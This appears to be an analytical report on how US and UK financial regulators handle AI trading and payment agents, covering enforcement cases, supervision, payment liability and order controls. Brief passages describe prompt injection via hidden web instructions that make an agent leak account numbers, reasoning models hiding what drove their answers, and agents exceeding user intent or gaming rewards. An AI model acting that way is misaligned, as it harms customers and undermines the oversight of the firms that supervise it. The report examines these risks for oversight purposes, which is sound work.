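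A similar unit error appeared in models that Aegon USA Investment Management built for Transamerica funds and other products. In *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018), the SEC found that the company had given the work to a recent business school graduate with no experience managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modelling. Meanwhile, marketing materials promoted the process as "emotionless" and as a way to limit human error.

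Internal auditors warned in autumn 2011 that nobody independently validated the models. An employee in the risk department objected to launching a fund before its model had been checked. The company launched the fund anyway, and within three days reviewers found that the model's allocations did not add up to 100 per cent. The company eventually found more than 50 errors in its models, including 1.77 entered instead of 1.77 per cent, which made the figure 100 times too large.

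In September 2013 the company stopped using that fund's model and told neither investors nor the fund's board. The following March, the funds' prospectuses first stated that the funds "may" use a model, although by then Aegon had abandoned or was largely ignoring its models. The SEC (2018) ordered four related companies to refund $97 million to investors. It also brought linked proceedings against two individuals, which it lists in *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022).

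The hedge fund manager Two Sigma settled in January 2025 over a weakness in how it controlled its models. By March 2019, employees knew that staff could change important settings in models already trading clients' money, but Two Sigma did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed more than a dozen models without permission, which led to trades the firm would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money and paid $90 million in penalties.

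### What examiners found in 2021

SEC examiners also inspected many automated advisers that never faced a public case. In a November 2021 alert, they reported that nearly all the firms they had examined received a letter listing deficiencies. More than half had problems with their advertising. Some lacked adequate procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that they rebalanced accounts as promised, which was Wahed's failing.

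Examiners also found that many firms did not test whether their platforms' advice suited clients' objectives, and that some asked clients too few questions to know what they needed. None of the five robo-adviser settlements, from Wealthfront to Betterment, was mainly about unsuitable advice. The SEC may have been content to let firms correct such problems privately after an examination.

### Were these cases about bad advice?

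Most of the ten cases depended on what firms said or failed to say, together with missing procedures. Some firms could have kept the same software and avoided the main charge by describing it accurately. Wealthfront would have needed to change only one sentence. Betterment could have told clients that it checked their accounts every other day, though that would not have excused its coding errors. The charges against Hedgeable, Delphia and Global Predictions concerned their marketing rather than the quality of their portfolios.

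Schwab is a harder case because disclosing its conflict of interest might not have been enough. Even if it had told clients that it held more of their money in cash than was good for them because its bank profited from the cash, it would still have had to give advice in their best interest. The SEC did not need to decide whether the cash allocation would have met that standard, because the disclosures were misleading.

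The model cases fit the pattern less well. AXA Rosenberg would very likely have lost its clients if it had told them that an important risk control did not work. The SEC's main charge against Two Sigma was a breach of fiduciary duty for failing to deal with a known weakness, which did not depend on a false statement to clients. Most of the ten firms' cases were about statements, but three quarters of the money they paid in penalties and repayments (about $594 million of roughly $791 million) came from AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Transamerica, where a model or the firm's control of it was also at fault.

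Even in the model cases, the SEC punished firms for failing to check their models, hiding errors or leaving known problems unfixed, not for using a reasonable method that produced poor results. This may partly reflect what is easiest to prove. An investigator can compare a promise of daily checks with the software's records, but needs expert evidence to show that no reasonable adviser would have chosen a particular portfolio. The legal duty may therefore cover more conduct than the SEC has charged.

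### Accurate disclosures and poor decisions

Suppose an investment adviser tells customers that its agent runs on another company's model, can make mistakes and may put a lot of money into a few shares. A customer asks for moderate risk, and the agent puts $7,000 of the customer's $10,000 into chip makers. The charges brought against Wealthfront or Delphia would not work here if everything the adviser told customers was true.

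The SEC could borrow one argument from the Transamerica case, where it reasoned that describing how the models were supposed to operate "necessarily implied that the models worked as intended". An adviser that offers to manage money at moderate risk may similarly imply that it has checked whether its agent can do so. A general warning about mistakes might not be enough if the adviser had never checked, or already knew that the agent often ignored instructions about risk.

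The adviser could also be liable for having poor procedures. In the AXA Rosenberg order, the SEC repeated its position that inadequate compliance policies are a violation even if the firm breaks no other rule. That position would help the SEC against an adviser that launched an agent without testing how it handled concentration, but much less against one whose agent had passed sensible tests.

Once an adviser knows about a fault, it has to act. The SEC found that AXA Rosenberg's companies breached their fiduciary duty by delaying the repair of an error in their investment model, as well as by concealing it. An adviser that learns its agent is overloading accounts with chip-maker shares can usually stop the agent from trading the same day, even if a proper fix takes months, so it would have trouble justifying a long delay.

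None of the ten cases involved a firm that described its product accurately, tested it properly and knew of no fault, but whose software still made poor decisions. The duty of care could in principle apply to such a firm. The SEC might persuade a court that no careful adviser would have let an agent put 70 per cent of a moderate-risk account into one industry. A breach would be much harder to prove if the agent regularly picked slightly worse funds than a good human adviser would.

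Compensation would also be harder to calculate. AXA Rosenberg's model had a specific error, so consultants could estimate how each portfolio would have performed without it. An agent's bad choice may not come from any identifiable error, and there may be no single correct portfolio to compare it with. Suppose the customer's account falls to $8,200 in a month when a portfolio with 60 per cent in shares would have fallen to $9,900 and one with 70 per cent in shares to $9,800. Both portfolios might count as moderate, so the agent's choices cost the customer either $1,700 or $1,600. The difference between the two estimates would be larger over several years, and the firm would argue for the one that made its agent look better. It could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing a comparison portfolio with the customer before the agent starts trading.

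## Customer outcomes, consent and redress in the United Kingdom

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires a UK firm to check how its customers fare, even if the firm describes its agent accurately and tests it properly. Since July 2023, the Duty has applied to products on sale. It covers authorised firms that can materially influence what happens to retail customers, including platforms that only carry out customers' orders.

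### What the Consumer Duty requires

The core of the Duty is the FCA's Principle 12, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three cross-cutting rules expand on it, requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four outcomes.

Under the products and services outcome, a firm designs each product for a defined group of customers. A firm that builds an agent for experienced traders should not offer it to everyone who opens the app. The price and value outcome requires a reasonable relationship between what customers pay and what they get. A fee of £20 a month is 12 per cent a year of a £2,000 account, and few agents would be worth that much. Under the consumer understanding outcome, the firm must give customers the information they need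 in time to make a decision. The consumer support outcome includes making a product about as easy to leave as to join, so a customer who turned an agent on with one tap should not have to phone a call centre to turn it off.

The FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm would reasonably have done, and a "good outcome" does not mean a guaranteed profit. A firm need not protect customers from risks that they understood and accepted. If a moderate-risk account falls 10 per cent along with the market, that loss does not show a breach. The FCA would have a much stronger case if the agent had put 70 per cent of the account into chip makers and the firm had never tested for concentration.

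In the UK, the suitability rules do not apply to a platform that neither recommends investments nor trades at its own discretion, but the Consumer Duty does. Such a platform can let customers connect outside AI agents without judging whether each order suits the customer, but it should consider what harm the connection could foreseeably cause and whether its warnings and limits work. It is uncertain how much more the platform must do, because a firm's responsibility depends on its role and the platform did not build the agent.

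Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, because the FCA decided not to give them that right. They depend on the FCA to enforce the Duty, or on the Financial Ombudsman Service to take it into account when they complain.

### Measuring what happens to customers

A firm must monitor its customers' outcomes, look for groups that do worse than others and act on what it finds. Its board must review the results at least once a year.

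Suppose 10,000 customers use a firm's agent for a year, and 9,500 gain 6 per cent while 500 lose 25 per cent. The average return is about 4.5 per cent, which looks respectable. A reviewer who checked the recommendations in 20 random accounts would have a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none of the customers who lost money. Under the Duty, the firm has to look for those 500 customers and find out what they have in common. They might all have typed a very short instruction, or they might be older customers who did not realise that the agent could trade options.

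Returns alone are a poor measure. If the same model buys the same shares for everyone, 10,000 accounts are closer to one test than to 10,000 independent ones, and a reckless agent that holds chip makers' shares will look skilful in a year when those shares do well. The firm would also have to measure how the agent behaves. It could track the largest share of each account in one industry and every cost the customer pays, including fees for models and data. It could also measure how many customers in a sample know whether their agent can sell without permission, and how long the agent keeps trading after a customer tells it to stop.

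An agent may trade on 250 days before directors read about it in a yearly board report, so a careful firm would also set automatic alerts. Mills found that the Duty works well when people make the decisions, but comes under pressure when an agent makes thousands of small ones. A customer's one-time consent may not be enough for an agent that acts continuously, and the customer may lose money before noticing a problem. Personalised prices are also difficult, because a firm may struggle to show whether a customer who pays more is getting a better service.

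### The senior manager's reasonable steps

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a UK financial firm must name the individuals responsible for its main activities and get the regulator to approve each person, who then has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine or ban the manager in charge of the activity involved, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

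A case about an ordinary computer system suggests how this might work for an agent. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its supplier properly. The bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

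A manager who rents a model from an AI company is in a similar position. Suppose the supplier changes the model on Friday, and on Monday the agent starts buying large amounts of chip-maker shares for moderate-risk accounts. The manager would have a good defence if they had arranged to be told about model changes, set a concentration limit, received an alert on Monday and stopped the agent that day. Their defence would be much weaker if they had only a letter from the supplier saying that the model was safe.

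According to Mills, the regime works well when the AI only recommends and a person decides. Once the agent acts and people observe, responsibility remains formally clear but becomes harder to exercise, because a manager may be unable to show meaningful control. No firm that responded to the study wanted to change who is accountable, but many wanted guidance on what counts as a reasonable step. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, asked for similar clarity where firms rely on unregulated technology companies.

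Jessica Rusu of the FCA said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, as reported in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Mills points out that personal liability has an advantage over fining firms, because a firm racing its competitors might treat fines as a cost of growth, while its managers are less likely to see damage to their own careers that way. But the regime does not cover the managers of an unauthorised company that makes an outside agent.

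### The Mills Review

The FCA published Mills' study on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions and looked ahead to 2030. Mills expected AI to move into almost every function of financial firms, customers to delegate more to agents, whoever controls those agents to gain market power, and both fraud and the defences against it to speed up.

Mills judged that the existing rules are sound but become harder to apply at different points on the study's five-level scale of autonomy. The licensing boundary is the first conduct rule affected, as soon as a general-purpose chatbot gives personal recommendations. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime remain workable up to higher levels of autonomy.

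Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

- Review the use of general-purpose AI models outside the regulatory perimeter, within three to six months.
- Coordinate more closely with other regulators at home and abroad.
- Monitor the move to autonomous systems, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime apply to them.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models used in finance.
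- Lay the foundations for agents that customers can trust, including a common protocol for identifying them.
- Use AI in the FCA's own supervision.
- Develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

In October, the FCA incorporated six of these into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA also announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster.

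Mills also commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults from Yonder Consulting. Twenty per cent said they would definitely or probably use AI that acts by itself towards pre-set goals, compared with 30 per cent for AI that asks permission each time and 36 per cent for AI that only makes recommendations. These products were hypothetical, and actual use is lower. Among people who had recently done a financial task, 16 per cent used AI for financial services, mostly for information or suggestions.

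In the survey, about 26 per cent of adults trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but only around two in five people could correctly identify what protection they would have. One focus group member asked about losses, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?" Mills also found that people who rely on AI uncritically are more open to letting it act for them, so the first customers to use an agent may be worse than most at spotting its mistakes.

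### The FCA's expectations of November 2026

The FCA said on 24 November that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether they build it or buy it, according to Albu. They must understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time and under stress. The regulator also expects firms to communicate transparently, O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*.

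The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who bring their own agents. A bank should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. This goes further than anything the SEC has said about outside agents, though the FCA left firms to answer these questions themselves.

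The FCA asked less of AI companies that are not financial firms. Albu reported that it expects them to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, and to support those disclaimers with safeguards. A disclaimer may do little for somebody who already trusts the chatbot. The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum doubts that consumers can manage AI's risks on their own.

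In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA suggested that people either approve each transaction or let the agent work within limits they have set. Business Quarter reported that the FCA also encouraged them to find out what protection they would have and to think about what personal information they share. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", in which technology companies, financial firms and policymakers will work on how agents should fit into the market.

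### How a customer delegates authority to an agent

The FCA's advice to set limits works only if somebody can check them. Before a customer appoints an agent, the bank confirms who the customer is, usually by asking for two kinds of proof, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, to stop a thief from appointing an agent to empty the account.

The bank then has to identify the agent. Payment companies are developing agent tokens, credentials that stand in for the customer's card details and work for only one agent. With a token, the bank can tell the agent's payments from the customer's and block the agent without cancelling the card. But the UK has no definition of an agent's identity, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the market's separate standards may not work together. It is also unclear whether an agent remains the same agent after its developer replaces the model.

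Next, the customer sets limits on the amount, the type of seller and the period. UK banks already offer something similar in variable recurring payments. A customer approves a recipient once, with a maximum for each payment and for each month, and payments within those limits need no further approval. An agent that shops around is harder to limit because the customer does not know in advance whom it will pay. An instruction such as "somewhere nice" is also harder for software to check than "no more than £200" or "hotels only".

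For each payment, the bank checks the token and the limits and keeps a record. The customer must also be able to revoke the agent's authority. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, once a customer withdraws consent to a series of payments, any later payment in the series is unauthorised. This protects customers well if they tell the bank, but if they only delete the agent's app, the bank may not know that anything has changed, and the agent may still hold a working token.

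Mills wants customers to be able to authorise AI agents to act for them, within set limits and with a right to revoke that authority, but found that current payment rules assume a human approves each payment.

### A hotel in the wrong Newcastle

A customer tells an outside agent to book a hotel in Newcastle for a wedding on Saturday, and authorises one payment of up to £200 to a hotel. The agent books a non-refundable room for £180. The date is right and the payment is within every limit the customer set, but the wedding is in Newcastle upon Tyne and the room is in Newcastle-under-Lyme, more than 130 miles away.

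The hotel has done nothing wrong, so the customer has no claim against it. The 14-day right to cancel most online purchases does not cover hotel rooms for specific dates. A credit card company can share a seller's liability for breaking a contract or making a false statement, but the hotel did neither.

The customer might argue that the payment was unauthorised, because the bank would then normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day. Under the 2017 regulations, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an agent with a budget of £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any single payment, so it is less clear what "unauthorised" means.

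In the hotel case, the bank probably has the better argument. The customer approved a payment of this size to this kind of business, and the regulations concern whether the customer consented to the payment, not whether the purchase was wise. Similarly, if an office assistant buys the wrong printer with a company card, the company has grounds to complain about the assistant but would struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

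The result might change if the agent spent £260. If the bank had agreed to enforce the £200 limit, the payment was outside the customer's consent and the bank would probably have to refund it. If the limit existed only in the developer's app, the bank received a valid instruction and could not have known about the limit. Customers are therefore safer if their bank enforces the limits.

A criminal might also manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a fake hotel's website. Since October 2024, UK payment providers have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. These rules do not cover card payments. They describe a criminal who deceives a consumer, and it is unsettled whether they protect a consumer whose agent was manipulated instead.

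### Who pays for the mistake

Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the customer, the developer, the payment provider or the seller is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong. In the hotel room case, liability depends heavily on who supplied the agent.

If the agent was the bank's own, the customer can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, so it can consider more than whether the payment was authorised. The customer could argue that a careful bank would have made its agent ask "Which Newcastle?" before buying a non-refundable room. That is a good complaint, and the bank might well have to pay the £180.

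If the agent came from an unauthorised developer, the ombudsman generally has no power over the developer. It could consider a complaint about the bank, but the bank only made a payment within the customer's limits. A customer who pays for the agent may have a claim against its developer under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill and does not let them exclude that duty. The customer would have to go to court and show that the developer had been careless. Few people would do that for £180, so the customer would usually bear the loss.

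The same division applies to the customer whose agent puts 70 per cent of a £10,000 account into chip makers. Payment rules are little help, because the dispute is about the trades. If a firm's agent chose the shares at its discretion, the ombudsman can consider whether they were suitable and whether the firm met the Consumer Duty. The ombudsman often estimates investment losses by comparing the account with a benchmark index, so it need not decide which portfolio would have been correct. If an outside agent chose the shares, the customer would have to show that the platform itself had done something wrong.

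In 2025 the government proposed to require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it had complied with the FCA's rules. That would give firms more certainty where the rules are precise. In a dispute over an AI agent, the firm and the customer would still have to argue about what a duty to "deliver good outcomes" required.

US law is harsher on a customer whose agent goes too far. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. But if a customer gives someone a card or login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The regulation's official commentary makes the customer fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority given. A bank could argue that this rule applies to the agent's provider or, if the agent is legally just a tool,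 that the customer made the payment. If either argument succeeded, the customer would bear the loss. Regulation E does not cover most purchases of securities through a broker, so it would not help with the purchase of the chip makers' shares.

| What goes wrong | UK payment rules | US Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps to its limits but buys the wrong thing | Probably authorised, so no refund | Authorised, so no refund |
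| The agent exceeds a spending limit | Probably a refund if the bank had agreed to the limit, otherwise unclear | Usually no refund for payments made before the customer tells the bank to stop |
| A thief steals the agent's credentials and uses them | Refund, less up to £35, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | Customer usually pays no more than $50 if they report promptly, but can lose more if they delay |

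### Should the FCA write rules for AI?

The FCA has so far declined to write conduct rules specifically for AI, and Mills largely supported that choice. More than 20 of the most advanced AI models came out between the start of the study in late 2025 and its publication, so a rule written for the first of them might have been out of date before the last was released. The Consumer Duty avoids this problem because it concerns what happens to customers, whatever technology a firm uses. A bank that confuses two places called Newcastle should face the same complaint whether an AI agent or a call-centre employee made the mistake.

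Specific rules could also encourage firms to do only what those rules list. If the FCA required a warning before every purchase, a firm might add the warning and consider that enough, even if its own data showed that nobody read it. UK Finance (2025), the banking trade body, argued that premature rules could slow useful products and that regulators should focus on points of genuine uncertainty. The four DRCF regulators agree that existing law applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *DRCF*.

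Lawyers at Freeths advised firms not to read the Mills study as a sign of light-touch regulation, and Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, saw it as a move away from a hands-off approach.

Critics worry that people are coming to trust these tools before any protection exists. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reported that a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, even though that advice lacks protection. The House of Commons Treasury Committee warned in January 2026 that waiting to see how AI developed could expose consumers to serious harm. A regulator may find it much harder to restrict a chatbot once millions of people use it for their finances. Broad duties also leave firms to guess what the FCA will accept, and customers may learn that a firm guessed wrong only after they lose money.

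The FCA's position is convincing for authorised firms. The Consumer Duty already applies to a bank's AI agent, and guidance with worked examples would probably help more than a new rulebook. The FCA has started to provide such guidance in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice.

This argument is much less convincing for an outside agent from an unauthorised developer, because the Duty cannot apply to a company outside the perimeter, however it is interpreted. FCA guidance also cannot change what the 2017 regulations mean by consent to a payment. The FCA seems to accept this limit on its guidance. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether payment regulation needed to change to support agents, according to Payment Expert (2026), and it is working on this with the Treasury. Bringing the developers of outside agents under financial regulation would also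 need the Treasury, which defines the perimeter. Mills suggested using an existing power that lets the Treasury regulate a particular activity without requiring full authorisation. Ministers could use this power to make the developer of any agent that spends customers' money join the ombudsman scheme. The customer who got a room in the wrong Newcastle could then complain to the ombudsman.

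## Supervision inside the firm

A US broker must supervise the people and systems it uses to do business, and FINRA can punish poor supervision even if no customer loses money. The UK's Senior Managers Regime holds named executives accountable for much of this supervision, while the US rules place the duty mainly on the firm and the supervisors it appoints.

### What Rule 3110 requires

FINRA Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. A broker can therefore meet this standard even if an employee breaks those rules.

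The broker must write down its procedures. It appoints principals, who are managers with a supervisory qualification, and assigns every registered employee to a supervisor. A principal must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The broker must also review staff messages, deal with complaints and inspect its offices. Supervisors generally cannot review their own work.

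Suppose a human broker recommends chip stocks three times in a week to a customer who wants moderate risk. The principal sees the trades on a list, asks the broker for an explanation, and may call the customer to check the explanation. An AI agent can probably answer the principal more fluently than the broker, but its answer may not give the real reason for the trades.

### Who is the supervised person?

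Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise "associated persons", a term that FINRA's by-laws essentially limit to human beings. A broker that offers its own agent therefore has to supervise the staff behind it, such as the manager who sets its trading limits and the engineers who write its standing instructions. The broker also has to review the agent's trades. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's supervisory and record-keeping obligations change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate content.

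Some of those staff need their own licence. Since 2017, employees have had to register with FINRA and pass an exam if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise that work day to day. FINRA wanted someone at each firm to understand both the strategy and the code. The requirement covers work on software that generates orders, but not software that only passes on complete orders.

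A broker's own agent seems to fit that description, but the customer, the broker and the model's developer all help shape its strategy. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic need not register, because they do not work for the broker. Switching to a new model may significantly modify the strategy even if the broker changes none of its own code.

FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts, Rule 3260, fits AI agents even less well. The customer must give written authority to a "stated individual or individuals", and a supervisor must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. If the law treats an agent's choices as the broker's, a literal reading would prevent the customer from naming the agent. On a looser reading, a person would still have to approve every trade in writing soon after the agent made it. Robinhood avoids both problems by saying that the customer makes all the decisions.

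### Reconstructing a decision

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. For each order, the broker records the terms, the account, the times and who entered it. If a customer placed the order online, a note saying so is enough. The broker must also keep its business communications, generally for three years. These records show what somebody traded and when, but they may not show the reason for the trade.

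If an agent sells an index fund because of a headline, a reviewer would need the customer's instruction, the firm's standing instructions, the model's version and settings, the news the agent read, the prices at the time, and every order the agent proposed, including any that the firm's software blocked. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when.

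A reviewer who has all this would learn more from running the agent 100 times on the saved information than from running it once, because the same model may respond differently each time. If it sells the fund 90 times, the sale was typical of that agent. If it sells three times, the sale was a rare choice, and the firm has to consider how many other customers' agents have made it.

The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out what influenced the decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A reviewer should therefore check an agent's explanation against the log of what it read and did.

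When a customer uses an outside agent, the AI company holds the record of their conversation, and it is unclear how much of it Robinhood's support staff can see. The securities record-keeping rules do not require the AI company to keep that record unless it is a broker or adviser. If a customer complains that they never told the agent to buy options, the broker may be unable to check.

### What FINRA has said about agents

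FINRA's December 2025 annual report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that nobody can easily trace the result. Agents may also disclose sensitive data or pursue a badly designed reward in ways that harm investors.

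Limits on trading do little to protect customers' data. Robinhood lets an outside agent read a customer's data, including account numbers, and a criminal who hides instructions in a web page might get the agent to reveal those numbers without placing an order.

In its report, FINRA asked firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions and restrict its behaviour, and where to involve a person, but did not prescribe answers. DLA Piper (2025) took the report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight, adapted quality-control testing, or both. On that reading, a firm might not need a person to approve each action if it tests the agent well enough.

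In January 2026, Ruppert described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. The agents hold conversations, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse, automate office work, and devise and execute trades. Ruppert noted that agents lack tacit knowledge, meaning what an experienced employee knows without written instructions. A broker that uses one agent to monitor another has to consider whether both run on the same model, because the monitoring agent might then overlook the other's mistakes.

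InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that no formal rule changes had yet appeared. None of the 23 priorities on FINRA's June agenda mentioned AI agents, though one was to modernise the supervision rules in late 2026 or later.

In July, FINRA proposed relaxing a related rule. Currently, a principal must approve most written promotions and recommendations before a broker sends them to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Under the proposal in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each broker would decide which kinds of message need advance approval, considering, for example, whether a message recommends an investment or seems tailored to one person. FINRA cited the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason, and took comments until 11 September.

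On the same day, FINRA (2026) proposed to stop requiring a principal's approval when an investment adviser is late in dividing a bulk order among its clients. It cited the "limited utility" of that approval in an automated environment. In both proposals FINRA moved away from having a person approve every item, though neither concerns trades that agents choose.

FINRA's next annual report, in December 2026, was more specific about agents. FINRA suggested keeping detailed activity logs, making clear who can shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. A broker can follow that last suggestion for an agent that summarises documents, but not for one it sells to customers to trade for them. By then, a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora. *5 AI-related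 steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges in the broker's name. The rule applies to brokers with access to an exchange or a similar trading system.

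Before an order leaves the broker, the broker's software must reject it if it would put the customer over a preset credit limit or the broker over a limit on its own total exposure. The software must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. It can apply these checks to single orders or to all the orders in a short period. It must also block any order that fails a legal requirement that applies before entry, or that involves a security the customer may not trade. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the system. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

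The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive" control, with a narrow exception for some checks that another broker performs. Neither a customer nor the developer of the customer's agent can therefore raise the limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

FINRA has found brokers that exempted certain types of order, let trading venues set their limits, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding them. It has also seen better practice with "soft blocks", which hold an order until an employee decides whether to release it. Some brokers make the employee record a reason, and a supervisor later checks whether the reason was good.

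### Knight Capital in 2012

Faulty trading software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, caused serious damage in less than an hour. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its first case under the Market Access Rule.

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was filled. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

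At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, the day the programme began, Knight's systems started emailing staff about a Power Peg error. They sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9.30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

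In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

Knight collected the unwanted shares in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC also found that the chief executive's certification did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

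A broker that offers trading agents could repeat several of these mistakes. It might replace a model on all but one of its servers, or write a limit into the agent's instructions without building it into the order system. Staff also need to know in advance how to stop all the agents at once, because Knight's staff made the problem worse by improvising.

### What the rule does to an outside agent's orders

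The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* questioned whether an agent's autonomous trades could satisfy Rule 3110 and the Market Access Rule. The Market Access Rule's checks apply to the order, whether a person or an agent chose the trade, as these examples from an account with $10,000 show.

| What the agent does | Relevant check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
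| Orders $70,000 of shares | Credit limit | Blocked |
| Offers $500 for a share that trades at $50 | Price | Blocked |
| Sends the same $300 order 30 times in a minute | Duplicates | Blocked |
| Puts $7,000 into three chip makers | None | Goes through |

The chip-maker order passes because the customer has the money, the price is normal and the size is small. The rule does not require the broker to compare the order with the customer's wish for moderate risk.

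Many retail brokers send their orders to large trading firms instead of directly to an exchange. The trading firm must then run the checks when it uses an exchange, but it may set one credit limit for the whole broker, and it knows little about individual customers. The broker would normally still check that the customer can pay.

Checks on individual orders can also miss what many agents do together. If 5,000 agents read the same story and each buys $2,000 of a small company's shares, each order is small but together they total $10 million. That could push the price up sharply if only $2 million of the shares trade on a normal day. Under Rule 3110, the broker still has to watch for manipulation, and this buying might look like a coordinated scheme. It might also look like the work of criminals, who Almazora reported are increasingly hijacking accounts to push up small companies' share prices.

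The software that runs these checks could also enforce a customer's own industry limit if the broker had reliable data on each company's industry.

### Asking a person to approve every trade

An obvious safeguard is for the agent to wait for a person to approve each trade, as Robinhood's in-app agents do by default. Finder noted that approvals for outside agents were still rolling out and that not every customer had them.

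If the broker's own staff had to approve the agents' trades, the broker could need hundreds of reviewers. Robinhood has reported about 200,000 agent accounts. If each placed ten trades a month, reviewers would face about 95,000 trades every trading day. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each trade and worked six productive hours a day could handle 180, so the broker would need about 530 reviewers. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $265 per account per year, well above the $150 that an adviser charging 1.5 per cent a year would collect on $10,000. At 30 seconds a trade, the broker would need about 130 reviewers, but they would have little time to read the customer's instructions.

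The customer has far less to review. Forty trades a month is about two each trading day, which take perhaps four minutes to review. Judging the trades is harder, since many people use an agent because they do not want to research shares themselves.

People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion, or to stop looking for problems it has not flagged, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a computer aid noticed 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to report, while students without one noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

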